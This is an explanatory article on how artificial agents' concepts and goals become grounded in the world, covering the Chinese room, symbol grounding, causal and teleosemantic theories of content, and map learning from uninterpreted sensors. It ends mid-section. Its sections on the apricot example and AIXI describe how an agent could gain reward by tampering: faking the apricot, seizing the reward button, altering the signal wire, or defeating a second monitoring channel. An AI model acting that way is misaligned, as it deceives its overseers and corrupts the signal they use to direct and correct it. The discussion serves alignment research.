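# How artificial agents' concepts and goals are grounded through sensors and actuators

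## Agents, sensors, actuators and the problem of grounding

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a robot that clears tables and a controller that keeps a vat of bacteria at the right temperature. Sensors, such as cameras and thermometers, deliver signals to the agent. Actuators, such as motors and heating elements, turn the agent's output signals into changes in the world. An agent's concept or goal is grounded when it concerns something in the world and not merely other internal states or signals. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have mostly studied the grounding of concepts. Researchers in AI safety came to the subject through goals, because the people who build an agent usually want some change in the world, while the agent has only signals to work with.

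"Grounding" has no settled definition, a problem Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) raise in *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens*. They distinguish a cognitivist sense from an enactivist one. In the cognitivist sense, elementary symbols are tied to regularities in sensory and motor signals, and compound concepts are grounded through those symbols. The enactivist sense stresses an agent's physical engagement with its environment through sensory input and motor output. Machine learning researchers often use the word more loosely for linking a phrase to a database entry, which connects one symbol to another without explaining how either connects to the world.

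### The perception-action loop

Most formal work divides time into steps. At each step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and sends out an action $a_t$. The history $h_t$ contains all the observations and actions so far. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) bases its definitions on these signals alone. An interface is a pair of finite sets, the possible actions and the possible observations, each with at least two members. An agent is a function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities over the next action. An environment is a function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over the next observation. The definitions are symmetric, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment.

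On this account an environment is a source of observations and nothing more. Two worlds that would answer every course of action with the same observations count as the same environment, whatever else differs between them. To speak of what lies behind the observations, a model needs a further term, the environment state $x_t$. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) includes one, and in simplified notation its loop runs:

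- $o_t \sim p_O(\cdot \mid x_t)$: the environment state fixes the probabilities of each observation.
- $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$: the agent's policy $\pi$ selects an action in light of the history.
- $x_{t+1} \sim p_X(\cdot \mid x_t, a_t)$: the action and the old state together shape the new state.

The agent never receives the state $x_t$ directly. A camera facing a table records the front of a cereal box, and the image is the same whether or not a cup stands behind the box. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods for training agents by reward, notes that researchers often assume the observation reveals the whole state, and then use one letter for the observation, the state of the world and the agent's internal state. This assumption is harmless in chess, where the board is the whole state, but it assumes away the gap between observation and world that grounding has to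 bridge.

### World models, utility functions and reward signals

An agent that plans needs a world model, which is a way to predict the results of its actions. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form in reinforcement learning as a learned model that compresses experience into internal states and runs them forward to compare possible courses of action. Those states are latent variables, which the agent infers but never observes. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, a recycling robot collects empty soda cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. Searching on a low battery has some chance of running the battery flat, and then someone has to rescue the robot. If the robot stores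 an estimate of that chance and uses it to choose what to do, it has a small world model.

A utility function assigns a value to histories or to environment states, and so defines what the agent pursues. One possible utility function for the recycling robot values each environment state by the number of cans in the bin. Another values each history by the number of times the can detector has fired. The two rank outcomes the same way as long as the detector works properly and nothing interferes with it.

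A reward signal is a number that a learning agent receives at each step, and training pushes the agent to increase its total over the long run. The recycling robot might get +1 for each can. A robot learning to leave a maze often gets −1 for every step it spends inside, and a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game. But even a well-chosen reward is an input to the agent, as an observation is. If the hypothesis is right, we can state any goal as a condition on the agent's inputs, and we need a separate argument to show that the goal concerns anything beyond them.

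### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

Before these formalisms existed, people already doubted whether anything in a computer is about the world. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a story and questions, and they cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He has done everything the computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that running a program is therefore never enough for understanding.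 He accepts that a machine could think, since he counts brains as machines.

One reply Searle considers is to put the computer in a robot that sees through a television camera and acts with arms and legs. He responds by supposing that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out drive the motors. He knows neither fact and goes on matching shapes as before, so in his view the camera and motors add no understanding. But he observes that anyone who offers this reply has already conceded that thinking takes more than symbol manipulation.

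Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, treats the Chinese room as a first example of a more general difficulty. A symbol system manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the system as describing things, but that interpretation depends on meanings in their heads, as it does with the words in a book. Harnad asks how the meanings could belong to the system itself. He illustrates the problem with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more symbols, so the learner never reaches what anything means. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard but not impossible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something close to it, because they already have a language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks no one could learn Chinese this way as a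 first language, even with everything ever written in Chinese. A purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position as the first-language learner.

When Harnad wrote, the standard answer was that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. A horse is distal, or out in the world, while the pattern it casts on a retina or camera chip is proximal and changes with every turn of the animal's head. A camera supplies these patterns but does not identify which come from horses and which from mules. Harnad proposes that a system learn to detect the features that reliably separate the two, and attach the name "horse" to whatever its horse detector picks out. Compound symbols can then get their grounding from simpler ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who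 learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad says little about action because he assumes that what holds for the senses will also hold for movement. He also limits the problem to models of the mind, since a program that does everything its makers want with ungrounded symbols does not need grounded ones.

Harnad and Searle agree that connecting a computer to sensors and actuators does not by itself settle whether its symbols mean anything. Harnad thinks nobody could reasonably ask for more than the right history of interaction with objects and the ability to discriminate, identify and describe them, but Searle requires causal powers equal to those of a brain. The robot version of Searle's Chinese room shows that the man inside cannot tell what the symbols stand for. It shows less about the robot, because theories of reference differ on whether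 a system's states can stand for something if nobody inside the system knows what they stand for.

### Concepts about things and goals about things

Philosophers call this directedness intentionality. Searle's definition covers both beliefs and desires, because both are about objects and states of affairs. For an artificial agent, it helps to ask separately what makes an internal state a concept of strawberries and what makes strawberries the thing the agent pursues.

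Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes a teacher who shows an AI system objects and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The system receives a pattern of webcam pixels. The teacher means to convey the concept of a strawberry that caused the pixels, but the labels fit the concept of the pixel pattern itself just as well. A system that learned the second concept and took it as its goal might satisfy that goal by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. Here a mistaken concept produces a mistaken goal, but a system with the right concept would not necessarily avoid the error.

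### The apricot on the plate

*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment section of Arbital, an explanatory website, gives the example of designers who want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent's two inputs are the image from a camera overlooking the room and a reward that it receives when a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. As long as only a real apricot can lead to a button press, an agent that learns to get the reward also learns to put an apricot on the plate.

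A more capable agent has other ways to get the reward. It could fool the observer with a fake apricot, take over the physical button, alter the link between the button and the signal the agent receives, or seize the channel that carries the signal. These are all cases of input tampering, in which the agent changes the output of its sensors or reward process without changing what they are supposed to measure, so there is still no real apricot on the plate.

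Arbital also gives the example a formal shape. Let the environment state consist of variables $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, with $x_1 = 1$ when there is an apricot on the plate, and let $r$ be the reward. During a first phase of training the designers confine the agent's actions to a narrow range, for example by clipping every number it outputs to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range only the first $m$ variables ever change. The others stay at zero, and while they do,

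$$r = x_1.$$

In the second phase, the range widens so that some settings of the remaining variables yield reward even when $x_1 = 0$, and the agent can reach these settings more often than it can deliver apricots. Arbital predicts that an agent trained by ordinary methods will produce apricots in the first phase and switch to these settings in the second.

Everything the agent meets in the first phase fits two goals equally well, "make $x_1$ equal 1" and "make $r$ equal 1". The equation therefore means that good behaviour in this phase, however much training data there is, is no evidence about which goal the agent has. This does not prove that the agent will end up with the second goal, since it could come out of the first phase pursuing apricots. Arbital's forecast needs the further premise that training continues after the range widens, so that the easier rewards strengthen whatever behaviour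 produced them.

The agent may have an excellent concept of an apricot throughout. To make a fake that fools the observer, it must know how apricots look and what the observer checks, so a better world model gives it more ways to get the button pressed. But an agent with no internal state about apricots could hardly have apricots as its goal. Grounded concepts are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a goal about the world.

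### Why sensors lie within the agent's reach

In the loop above, the rule $p_O$ that turns environment states into observations never changes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing he does in the game can change how the screen works. The paper's other character, Emmy, is inside the world she is trying to change. Embedded agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them.

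The leading formal example of an agent in Alexei's position is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Although AIXI is outside the environment, it can still tamper with a reward source inside it, such as a button its programmers press when they like what it does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want.

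Two of the four ways to cheat in the apricot example, the wax apricot and the captured button, are ordinary changes to $x_t$ and can leave the rule from states to observations unchanged. The other two, altering the wire or the input channel, also require the sensing apparatus to be part of $x_t$, as it is for any physical machine. For Christov-Moore and colleagues, the basic condition of embodiment is that an agent's sensors, policy and actuators are a subset of the environment's state, so that changes in the environment can change how the agent senses and acts. *Artificial Agency Program* includes part of this idea in its equations by giving the sensing channel a capacity that one component of the agent's action can alter. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and defines the whole agent, including its inputs, as a region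 of the environment's state space. One case it considers is an idealised agent that reads from and writes to its own internal boundary, and so has full control over its experience.

In their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's motors and sensing hardware as part of the environment, because the agent includes only what it can change arbitrarily. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's arbitrary control. The learning problem is well posed only if this condition holds, but no hardware enforces it. A robot cannot set its camera's output to arbitrary values, but it may be able to point the camera at a photograph.

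Moving the boundary between agent and environment doesn't help either. If the camera counts as part of the robot, tampering with it just becomes a form of self-modification. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that there are often several reasonable places to draw the boundary (a stick in a person's hand could fall on either side), and that the choice can change key quantities, including which policy is best.

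What an agent can interfere with depends on its range of actions. A chess program that can output only legal moves cannot change the code that scores the game, while a robot with hands and a screwdriver can take the camera off the wall. Designers can add a second channel that signals when something has interfered with the first. But according to Arbital, the second channel is also a physical thing in the room, and an agent whose range of actions keeps growing will eventually be able to interfere with it too.

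## What makes an internal state stand for something outside the agent

Suppose the agent that watches the plate has an internal state, $A$, that switches on whenever an apricot is on the plate. Its designers will probably label $A$ "apricot". But $A$ also switches on whenever a round orange thing is on the plate, and whenever a certain kind of pixel pattern arrives from the camera. The label is the designers' interpretation, and Harnad's problem was to find what could connect $A$ to apricots without relying on anyone's interpretation. Most philosophers who have tried to solve it look either at what causes the state or at what the state does for the system.

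### What causes the state

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to introduce the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. Dennis Stampe helped to revive this idea in 1977. In the simplest version, states of type $R$ represent $C$s if and only if $C$s cause $R$s.

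The simple theory makes mistakes impossible. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Paper has now caused the person's cat state, so on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and the person was right. Anything else the person might mistake for a cat also becomes part of what the state represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. By the same reasoning, if a wax apricot switches on $A$, then $A$ stands for apricots or wax apricots, and the agent has made no mistake.

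One fix is to say that a state stands only for what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes a fox that looks like a dog at dusk, but not the dog's image on the retina, which is also there in good light. It also doesn't explain why the state should keep its meaning in poor light, rather than meaning "dog" at noon and "dog or fox" at dusk.

Fodor's own repair is that a state represents the cause on which all its other causes depend. Foxes trigger the dog state only because dogs do, but dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not, so the state represents dogs. This rule gives the wrong answer for the camera. Suppose only one pixel pattern switches on $A$. If apricots turned blue, they would stop switching on $A$, but the pattern would still do so. If the pattern stopped switching on $A$, apricots would stop too. The apricots' effect on $A$ therefore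 depends on the pattern's, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's rule $A$ stands for the pattern rather than for apricots. In a realistic agent, many patterns switch on $A$, and there may be no single cause on which the rest depend. In that case, $A$ has no content under the theory.

### What the state is for

The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure. These causes are the same whether the tube serves as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge, so what it measures depends on its function.

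Functional theories, which philosophers call teleosemantic, apply this to internal states. They cannot define function by a designer's purposes, because a purpose is itself about something, and aboutness is what the theories are meant to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their defenders usually define a part's function as the effect for which selection favoured parts of that type. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function. Because a part can fail to do what it is supposed to do, these theories can allow for internal states that are in error.

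Fred Dretske built his theory on indication. An event $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if, given certain background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1.$$

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only visitors ring it. If squirrels start ringing doorbells too, it no longer does. So, unlike representation, indication cannot be wrong. Dretske proposes that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function when evolution or learning recruits it for that job.

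Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a state, which she calls its consumers. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there really was danger, so the splash means danger. On her account, it can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as enough are real.

These theories can apply to artificial agents as well as animals. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats training as similar to natural selection, in that it determines which dispositions survive and so helps set what counts as success for a trained network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise holds that an artificial system's states can acquire content once the system interacts with an environment, learns from feedback and settles into stable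 patterns of success and failure.

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, who has no past but is, by accident, physically identical to a person. A strictly historical theory of content has the odd consequence that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing. It also implies that if a network's weights matched those of a trained network by pure chance, only the trained network would have concepts, even though no measurement could distinguish the two. In the forum debate *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant would grant Swampman meaningful thoughts, because the best explanation of them is still that they are optimised to match the world. Another replies that this gives up the theory, since history no longer makes the thoughts meaningful. The dispute matters less for ordinary copies of a trained network, because copying causally links them to the original's training.

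### The fly, the speck and the retina

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things around a pond are flies, so the habit keeps the frog fed. The state in its visual system that triggers the snap might represent the fly, the small dark moving thing, or the pattern of light on the retina. All three belong to one causal chain, and the frog's ancestors needed every link, because they got food by detecting specks and detected specks by responding to patterns on the retina. The distality problem is how to determine how far out along this chain a state's content lies.

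The apricot camera has the same three readings, and they differ over what counts as an error:

| What the state concerns | In the frog | In the camera agent | Wax apricot on the plate | Photograph held up to the lens, plate empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | a fly | an apricot | error | error |
| The way it looks | a small dark moving thing | a round orange thing on the plate | no error | error |
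| The signal at the sensor | a pattern on the retina | a pattern of pixels | no error | no error |

If $A$ concerns only the pixels, the agent cannot be wrong about the plate, because it has no view about the plate.

Dretske used marine bacteria to illustrate the problem of whether a state stands for a distant condition or a nearby signal of it. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Adding a second route, such as a light sensor, doesn't settle the question, because the state could then stand for the proximal condition "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske concluded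 that a state has a definite distal content only if the creature can go on learning new routes to the same thing, so that no fixed list of signals covers them all. Barry Loewer objected that the creature stops learning when it dies, which fixes the list. An artificial agent's list is fixed sooner, when its engineers stop training it.

On Millikan's theory, the frog's state means frog food, because food nourishes the frog and light and retinal images do not. Critics reply that a frog can't use food it cannot see, so the light and the image may also be among the conditions for success. Paul Pietroski added a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to get it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are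 fewer snorf this way. Millikan accepts this result, even though the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what its visual system responds to. The system does not respond to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. Nor, in her view, does the state represent the pattern on the retina, since the frog responds to that pattern as a means of responding to the speck, and not the reverse. *How Frogs See the World* proposes to settle such disputes by asking which content fits the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, instead of relying on intuition. But no solution is generally accepted, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts this indeterminacy among the main reasons for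 thinking the whole project might fail.

These theories have different implications for the camera too. On Neander's theory, if a good wax apricot and a real one send the same light to the lens, $A$ can represent only a round orange thing. On Millikan's, what $A$ represents depends on why acting on $A$ succeeded during training. Suppose the agent's arm stops moving fruit once $A$ is on, and training strengthened that habit whenever the observer pressed the button. The observer was looking at the plate, not the camera's output, so the pixels alone never led to a press. This supports the view that $A$ represents an apricot, although "something the observer will take for an apricot" also fits the training record. If a program had computed the reward from the camera image, the pixels alone would have been enough to produce a reward, and the case for the apricot would be much weaker.

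Researchers can also alter the activity inside an artificial agent's network directly and watch what changes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates two conditions on content: information, which concerns what causes a state, and use, which concerns the processing and behaviour that the state causes. Researchers study use through these interventions. Switching $A$ on by hand could show that $A$ stops the arm, but not whether $A$ concerns apricots or orange things, because the arm would stop in either case.

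### A condition that allows no meaning in advance

Accounts that explain a symbol's meaning by training usually include a teacher, and Fodor thought they relied on the teacher's intentions to fix that meaning. Suppose a student learns to apply a mental symbol to dogs, finishes training, and then applies it to a fox. The same fox would have triggered the symbol on the last day of training, so the student might just as well have learned "dog or fox". We call applying it to the fox a mistake because we know the teacher meant dogs, but what a teacher means is the kind of fact the theory was supposed to explain.

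In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) set a requirement for any solution, the zero semantic commitment condition. A solution may not assume that the agent has built-in meanings, and it may not let anyone who already understands meanings supply them from outside. The agent may have sensors, actuators, memory and algorithms, as long as none of these is itself semantic. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals and found that all of them broke the condition.

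Harnad's proposal was one of the eight. Taddeo and Floridi imagine PERC, an agent with a digital video camera, meant to form the category "quadruped animal" by extracting the features its images share. If PERC's neural network learns from labelled examples, the person who chose the labels has supplied the category. If it learns without labels, it still needs built-in biases about which features matter, and someone has to check that the resulting groups make sense. Training Yudkowsky's AI system with a teacher who sorts strawberries would also fail, because the teacher supplies the category.

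Their own proposal, *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), starts from action. Its example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory and consists of two machines:

- The first machine deals with the environment. Each interaction $e$, such as a turn to the left, puts it into an internal state $S = f(e)$.
- The second machine reads that state in less detail, so that a turn of 32 degrees becomes simply a left turn. It attaches an arbitrary symbol, $g(S) = g(f(e))$, and stores the pair. When a similar state comes in again, it reuses the symbol.

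At first, the symbol means the internal state that accompanies the action, whatever the action was for. If the second machine, which reads these states, cannot tell left turns from right turns, its symbol means "turning". These groupings follow from how coarsely the hardware reads the states, and nobody chooses them. To explain how robots could come to use the same symbol consistently, Taddeo and Floridi appeal to two processes that involve no trainer. One is Hebb's rule, by which connections grow stronger with use. The other is simulated evolution, in which the local environment gives more energy to robots that form stable pairings of symbols and states.

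Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that Taddeo and Floridi's proposal cannot meet its own condition. They had rejected other robots because something built in, or a teacher, marked certain results as successes. If FOTOC has such a standard of success, it breaks the condition as they applied it to those robots. If it has none, nothing it does is better or worse than anything else, and it is like a sunflower turning towards the light, which Taddeo and Floridi themselves use as an example of behaviour that needs no semantic resources. Müller also notes that evolution works through innate traits and outside influences, which the condition seems to exclude.

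The objection looks right, and it connects with the problem of error. FOTOC's stored rule attaches the same symbol to every state that the second machine classifies as similar, so no use of the symbol would count as wrong. The simple causal theory had the same fault. The energy bonus in the simulated evolution does add a standard of success, but then the symbol's meaning depends on that standard, whereas Taddeo and Floridi attributed it to action alone.

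Müller's remedy is to include the system's goals in the statement of the problem. Having a semantics means being able to use symbols rightly or wrongly, which for Müller requires an agent with goals. Plants have goals but no semantics, so assuming that an agent starts with goals does not assume that it starts with meanings. Müller's earlier paper *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009) argues that a purely computational mind could never ground its symbols, because either their meaning is innate or the mind starts with no thoughts with which to ground them. In 2015 he separates the hard problem of how physics gives rise to meaning at all from the easy problem of how to explain the abilities that meaning gives us and reproduce them in artificial agents, and he thinks only the easy problem is urgent.

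Some theories start from goals. David Papineau holds that a desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, and that a belief's content is whatever must be true for acting on the belief to satisfy the desire. Someone who wants food and walks to the fridge believes that there is food in the fridge, because the walk will get them food only if there is some there. On this view, the content of the apricot agent's $A$ depends on what the agent wants. If training favoured its drive because the drive produced button presses, then $A$ concerns whatever must be true for acting on $A$ to produce a press. Designers may therefore be unable to fix an agent's concepts before choosing its goal.

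van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, ties all aboutness to a single goal. In this theory an organism carries an internal estimate of its own expected rate of reproduction. When the estimate is low, the organism varies its behaviour more, and when it is high, less. Lineages with bad estimates die out, so the estimate is about the true rate, and its components, such as a factor for danger, are about the things that affect that rate. The estimate can also include irrelevant factors, which leaves room for error. But the mechanism depends on self-reproduction, which van Hateren thinks would probably be unacceptable in artificial agents, and it is unclear whether any other goal could replace it.

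### Armstrong's thermostat, human and robot

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Stuart Armstrong asks how well a particular symbol tracks a particular thing, rather than how symbols could get meaning in principle. Let $X$ be a variable inside the agent, $T$ a variable in the world, and $\mathcal{E}$ a set of environments. Then $X$ is a symbol for $T$ in $\mathcal{E}$ if and only if knowing $X$ lets one predict $T$ well within $\mathcal{E}$. One measure of this is the conditional entropy $H(T \mid X)$, the uncertainty about $T$ that remains once $X$ is known. Lower values mean better prediction.

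The set $\mathcal{E}$ matters because people usually show that a system lacks understanding by finding a case where it makes an error. A network trained only on black cats and white dogs has an output that stands equally for "cat" and "black". Nothing in its training environment determines which one the output stands for, because every cat there is black and every black animal is a cat, but a white cat would distinguish the two.

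Armstrong compares three measurers of temperature: a thermostat, a human who is highly motivated to report the right answer and may use instruments, and an idealised superintelligent robot with the same motivation. The comparison is a thought experiment, and it widens the set of environments step by step:

- In a narrow range of laboratory settings, the internal variables of all three track the temperature.
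- Across typical environments, the human and the robot still do well. The thermostat sometimes fails, for example when its thermometer is left in the sun or when someone swaps the wire that carries the signal. The variable inside it follows the current in the wire much more closely than the temperature, so Armstrong concludes that it is really measuring current.
- When a rather stupid adversary interferes, the human and the robot protect their instruments. The thermostat is helpless.
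- When the adversary is very intelligent, the human's estimate comes apart from the temperature, but the robot sees through the tricks.
- Across all possible environments, even the robot fails somewhere.

On this test, grounding is a matter of degree and always relative to a set of environments. This is useful to engineers, who can ask whether a state will keep tracking apricots where they plan to use the agent. The test also explains why the thermostat's state is interpreted as standing for something proximal and the robot's for something distal. The thermostat has only one way to detect temperature, while the robot has many ways to detect its target and can check them against each other, much as Dretske required.

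Correlation alone does not rule out the proximal reading. If the robot computes its estimate from its history of observations, the estimate perfectly matches some complicated function of that history in every environment, including those where it gets the temperature wrong. We need a further reason to say that the estimate stands for temperature, such as how the robot uses it. Armstrong's set-up contains such a reason, because the human and the robot are trying to get the temperature right, which is why they move a thermometer out of the sun. This explanation relies on goals, as Müller said it must.

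The agent itself can also be the hostile party, for example by holding a picture up to its own camera. But it knows it has done this, so its estimate of whether there is an apricot on the plate could still pass Armstrong's test.

### Agents whose inputs have always been artificial

On all these accounts except FOTOC's, a state's content depends on things outside the agent, a view philosophers call externalism. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies this view to AI systems, arguing that an agent's connections to its environment and society help determine what its states represent, so their content can't be identified from the agent's computations alone.

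Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a word refers to trees only if its user has the right kind of causal connection to trees. He imagined brains that have always floated in a vat, where a computer feeds their nerve endings the signals that a normal life would produce. The vat came about by chance, so no maker's idea of trees could have shaped the signals, and the brains have no such connection to trees. On this view, when one of them thinks "there is a tree", its thought is about the trees in the image, the electronic impulses that cause the experience, or the features of the program that produce those impulses. That thought may well be true. But if the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", "vat" refers to something in the image or the program, and the thought is false.

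Putnam left open which of the three the word refers to, and choosing among them is a version of the distality problem. His argument also depends on the brains' whole history. A brain removed from a person last night would still have thoughts about trees, at least at first, because the person had spent years among them.

An agent trained entirely in a simulated kitchen is in a similar position to Putnam's brain in a vat. Its state $A$ has always switched on in response to a data structure that the simulator draws as an apricot. On a causal theory, $A$ stands for that structure, and a goal of putting apricots on plates is a goal about the simulator's memory. The agent is not deceived, and it achieves its goal when that memory holds the right data. Unlike Putnam's vat, the simulator has makers, who modelled its apricots on real ones. Causal theorists would need a separate argument to show that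 this indirect link is enough for $A$ to refer to real apricots.

Suppose the engineers then install the trained agent in a physical robot. On a strictly historical theory, the first real apricot that switches on $A$ produces an error, because training selected $A$ for tracking something else. Further training in the real kitchen could give $A$ a new function, and then it would stand for real apricots. Conversely, if an agent covers its camera with a screen and keeps learning from what the screen shows, $A$ may eventually stand for pictures, and the agent's reports of apricots would then be true.

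## How acting turns raw signals into concepts of space and objects

A theory of content is meant to explain what a state such as $A$ stands for in an agent that already has it. But a newly built agent may have no such states. At each step it receives one list of numbers and sends out another, and nothing in the lists marks one number as a distance and another as a battery voltage. Several research groups have studied how far such an agent can get towards concepts of space and objects by moving and tracking how its inputs change.

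### What movement adds to watching

When the image from a camera shifts to the left, either the scene has moved left or the camera has turned right. An agent that controls the camera can turn it and see whether the old image comes back. In 1905, Henri Poincaré based an account of space on this kind of test, and *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016) develops that account. If a red ball you are looking at moves a metre away, the input to your eye changes, but you can restore it by walking a metre in the same direction. Poincaré called such changes compensable. If the ball turns blue instead, walking will not restore the old input. An agent could therefore separate changes of position from changes of colour by checking which ones its own movements can undo, without first knowing what position is.

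Acting also lets the agent run experiments. It can repeat one action in many places, or keep still and see what changes without it. A video filmed by someone else may contain the same images, but it lacks the motor commands that preceded them, and an agent watching it cannot choose what to try next.

### A robot that does not know what its sensors are

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, used this idea to get from raw signals to a simple map. Their agent was a learning program that controlled a simulated robot in a room six metres by four. The robot had 29 sensors: a ring of 24 distance sensors, one of which always read 0.2, a battery gauge, and a compass with four outputs. Its two motor signals drove a left and a right tread, like a tank's. The agent started with only the information that it received 29 numbers and sent out two, and that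 nothing moved when it sent zeros.

It began by wandering, choosing a random pair of motor signals and holding it for one second before choosing again. Five minutes of this gave it 3,000 observations. It then compared every pair of sensors, $i$ and $j$, by the average gap between their readings over $T$ time steps:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lvert o_{t,i} - o_{t,j} \rvert$$

The agent also compared how often each sensor took each value, which helps to distinguish different kinds of sensor. Neighbouring distance sensors usually give similar readings because they face the same stretch of wall. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring do not, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them. The agent put all the sensors in a chain into one group, so the 23 working distance sensors formed a single group. The broken sensor, the battery gauge and the four compass outputs each remained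 alone.

Next, the agent looked for an arrangement of 23 points in which the distance between any two matched $d_{ij}$. An exact match can require up to 22 dimensions, but two captured most of the variation. In two dimensions, the points formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor was. The agent had worked out the layout of its sensors from how similar their readings were. Pierce and Kuipers also tried the method on a simulated camera with 25 light receptors that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast, and it recovered the camera's five-by-five grid.

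Once the agent knew the layout, it could detect motion, because a pattern that passes from one sensor to the next has moved in a particular direction. It tried a range of motor settings, each many times and in many places, and averaged the motion each produced around the ring. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that combine to produce many others, and identified two that the motors could produce directly. These were turning on the spot, with the treads running in opposite directions, and moving straight ahead, with the treads running together. The agent now had one control for each of the robot's degrees of freedom. It arrived at the same two controls on a robot whose motor signals set turning and forward speed directly.

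The agent then built candidate features out of the readings and tested whether it could predict how its two controls would change them. Individual distance readings failed this test, because turning changed them unpredictably. The feature that passed was a local minimum, a reading lower than those around it, which the agent tracked as it moved from sensor to sensor. Turning had no effect on the value $y$ of this minimum. The effect of moving ahead at speed $u$ depended on the minimum's position $k$ in the ring:

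$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m_k u$$

The learned number $m_k$ was negative when the minimum was in front of the robot, positive when it was behind, and zero when it was directly to one side. The agent had found a quantity, $y$, that it could control. An engineer would call $y$ the distance to a nearby wall, but the agent had no concept of a wall.

The agent used the equation to work out how to bring $y$ to a target value and when it could move ahead without changing $y$. While moving this way, it learned how small turns affected $y$ and used such turns to correct its course. An observer would have seen the robot following walls.

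In the last stage, the agent turned the continuous room into a finite set of situations. Each behaviour ran until it finished or another became available. The agent named the sensor readings, or view, at each stopping point, and reused the name if it later met nearly identical readings. It recorded its experience as triples of a starting view, a behaviour and the view that followed. In one demonstration, the researchers chose the behaviours, and the robot went round the room, named 12 views, and recognised a corner when it returned to it. The triples form a simple map, but two places that look alike would share a name, and Pierce and Kuipers only outline how an agent could tell them apart.

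### What the robot was given

The agent was never told about walls or distances, but its designers gave it a great deal else:

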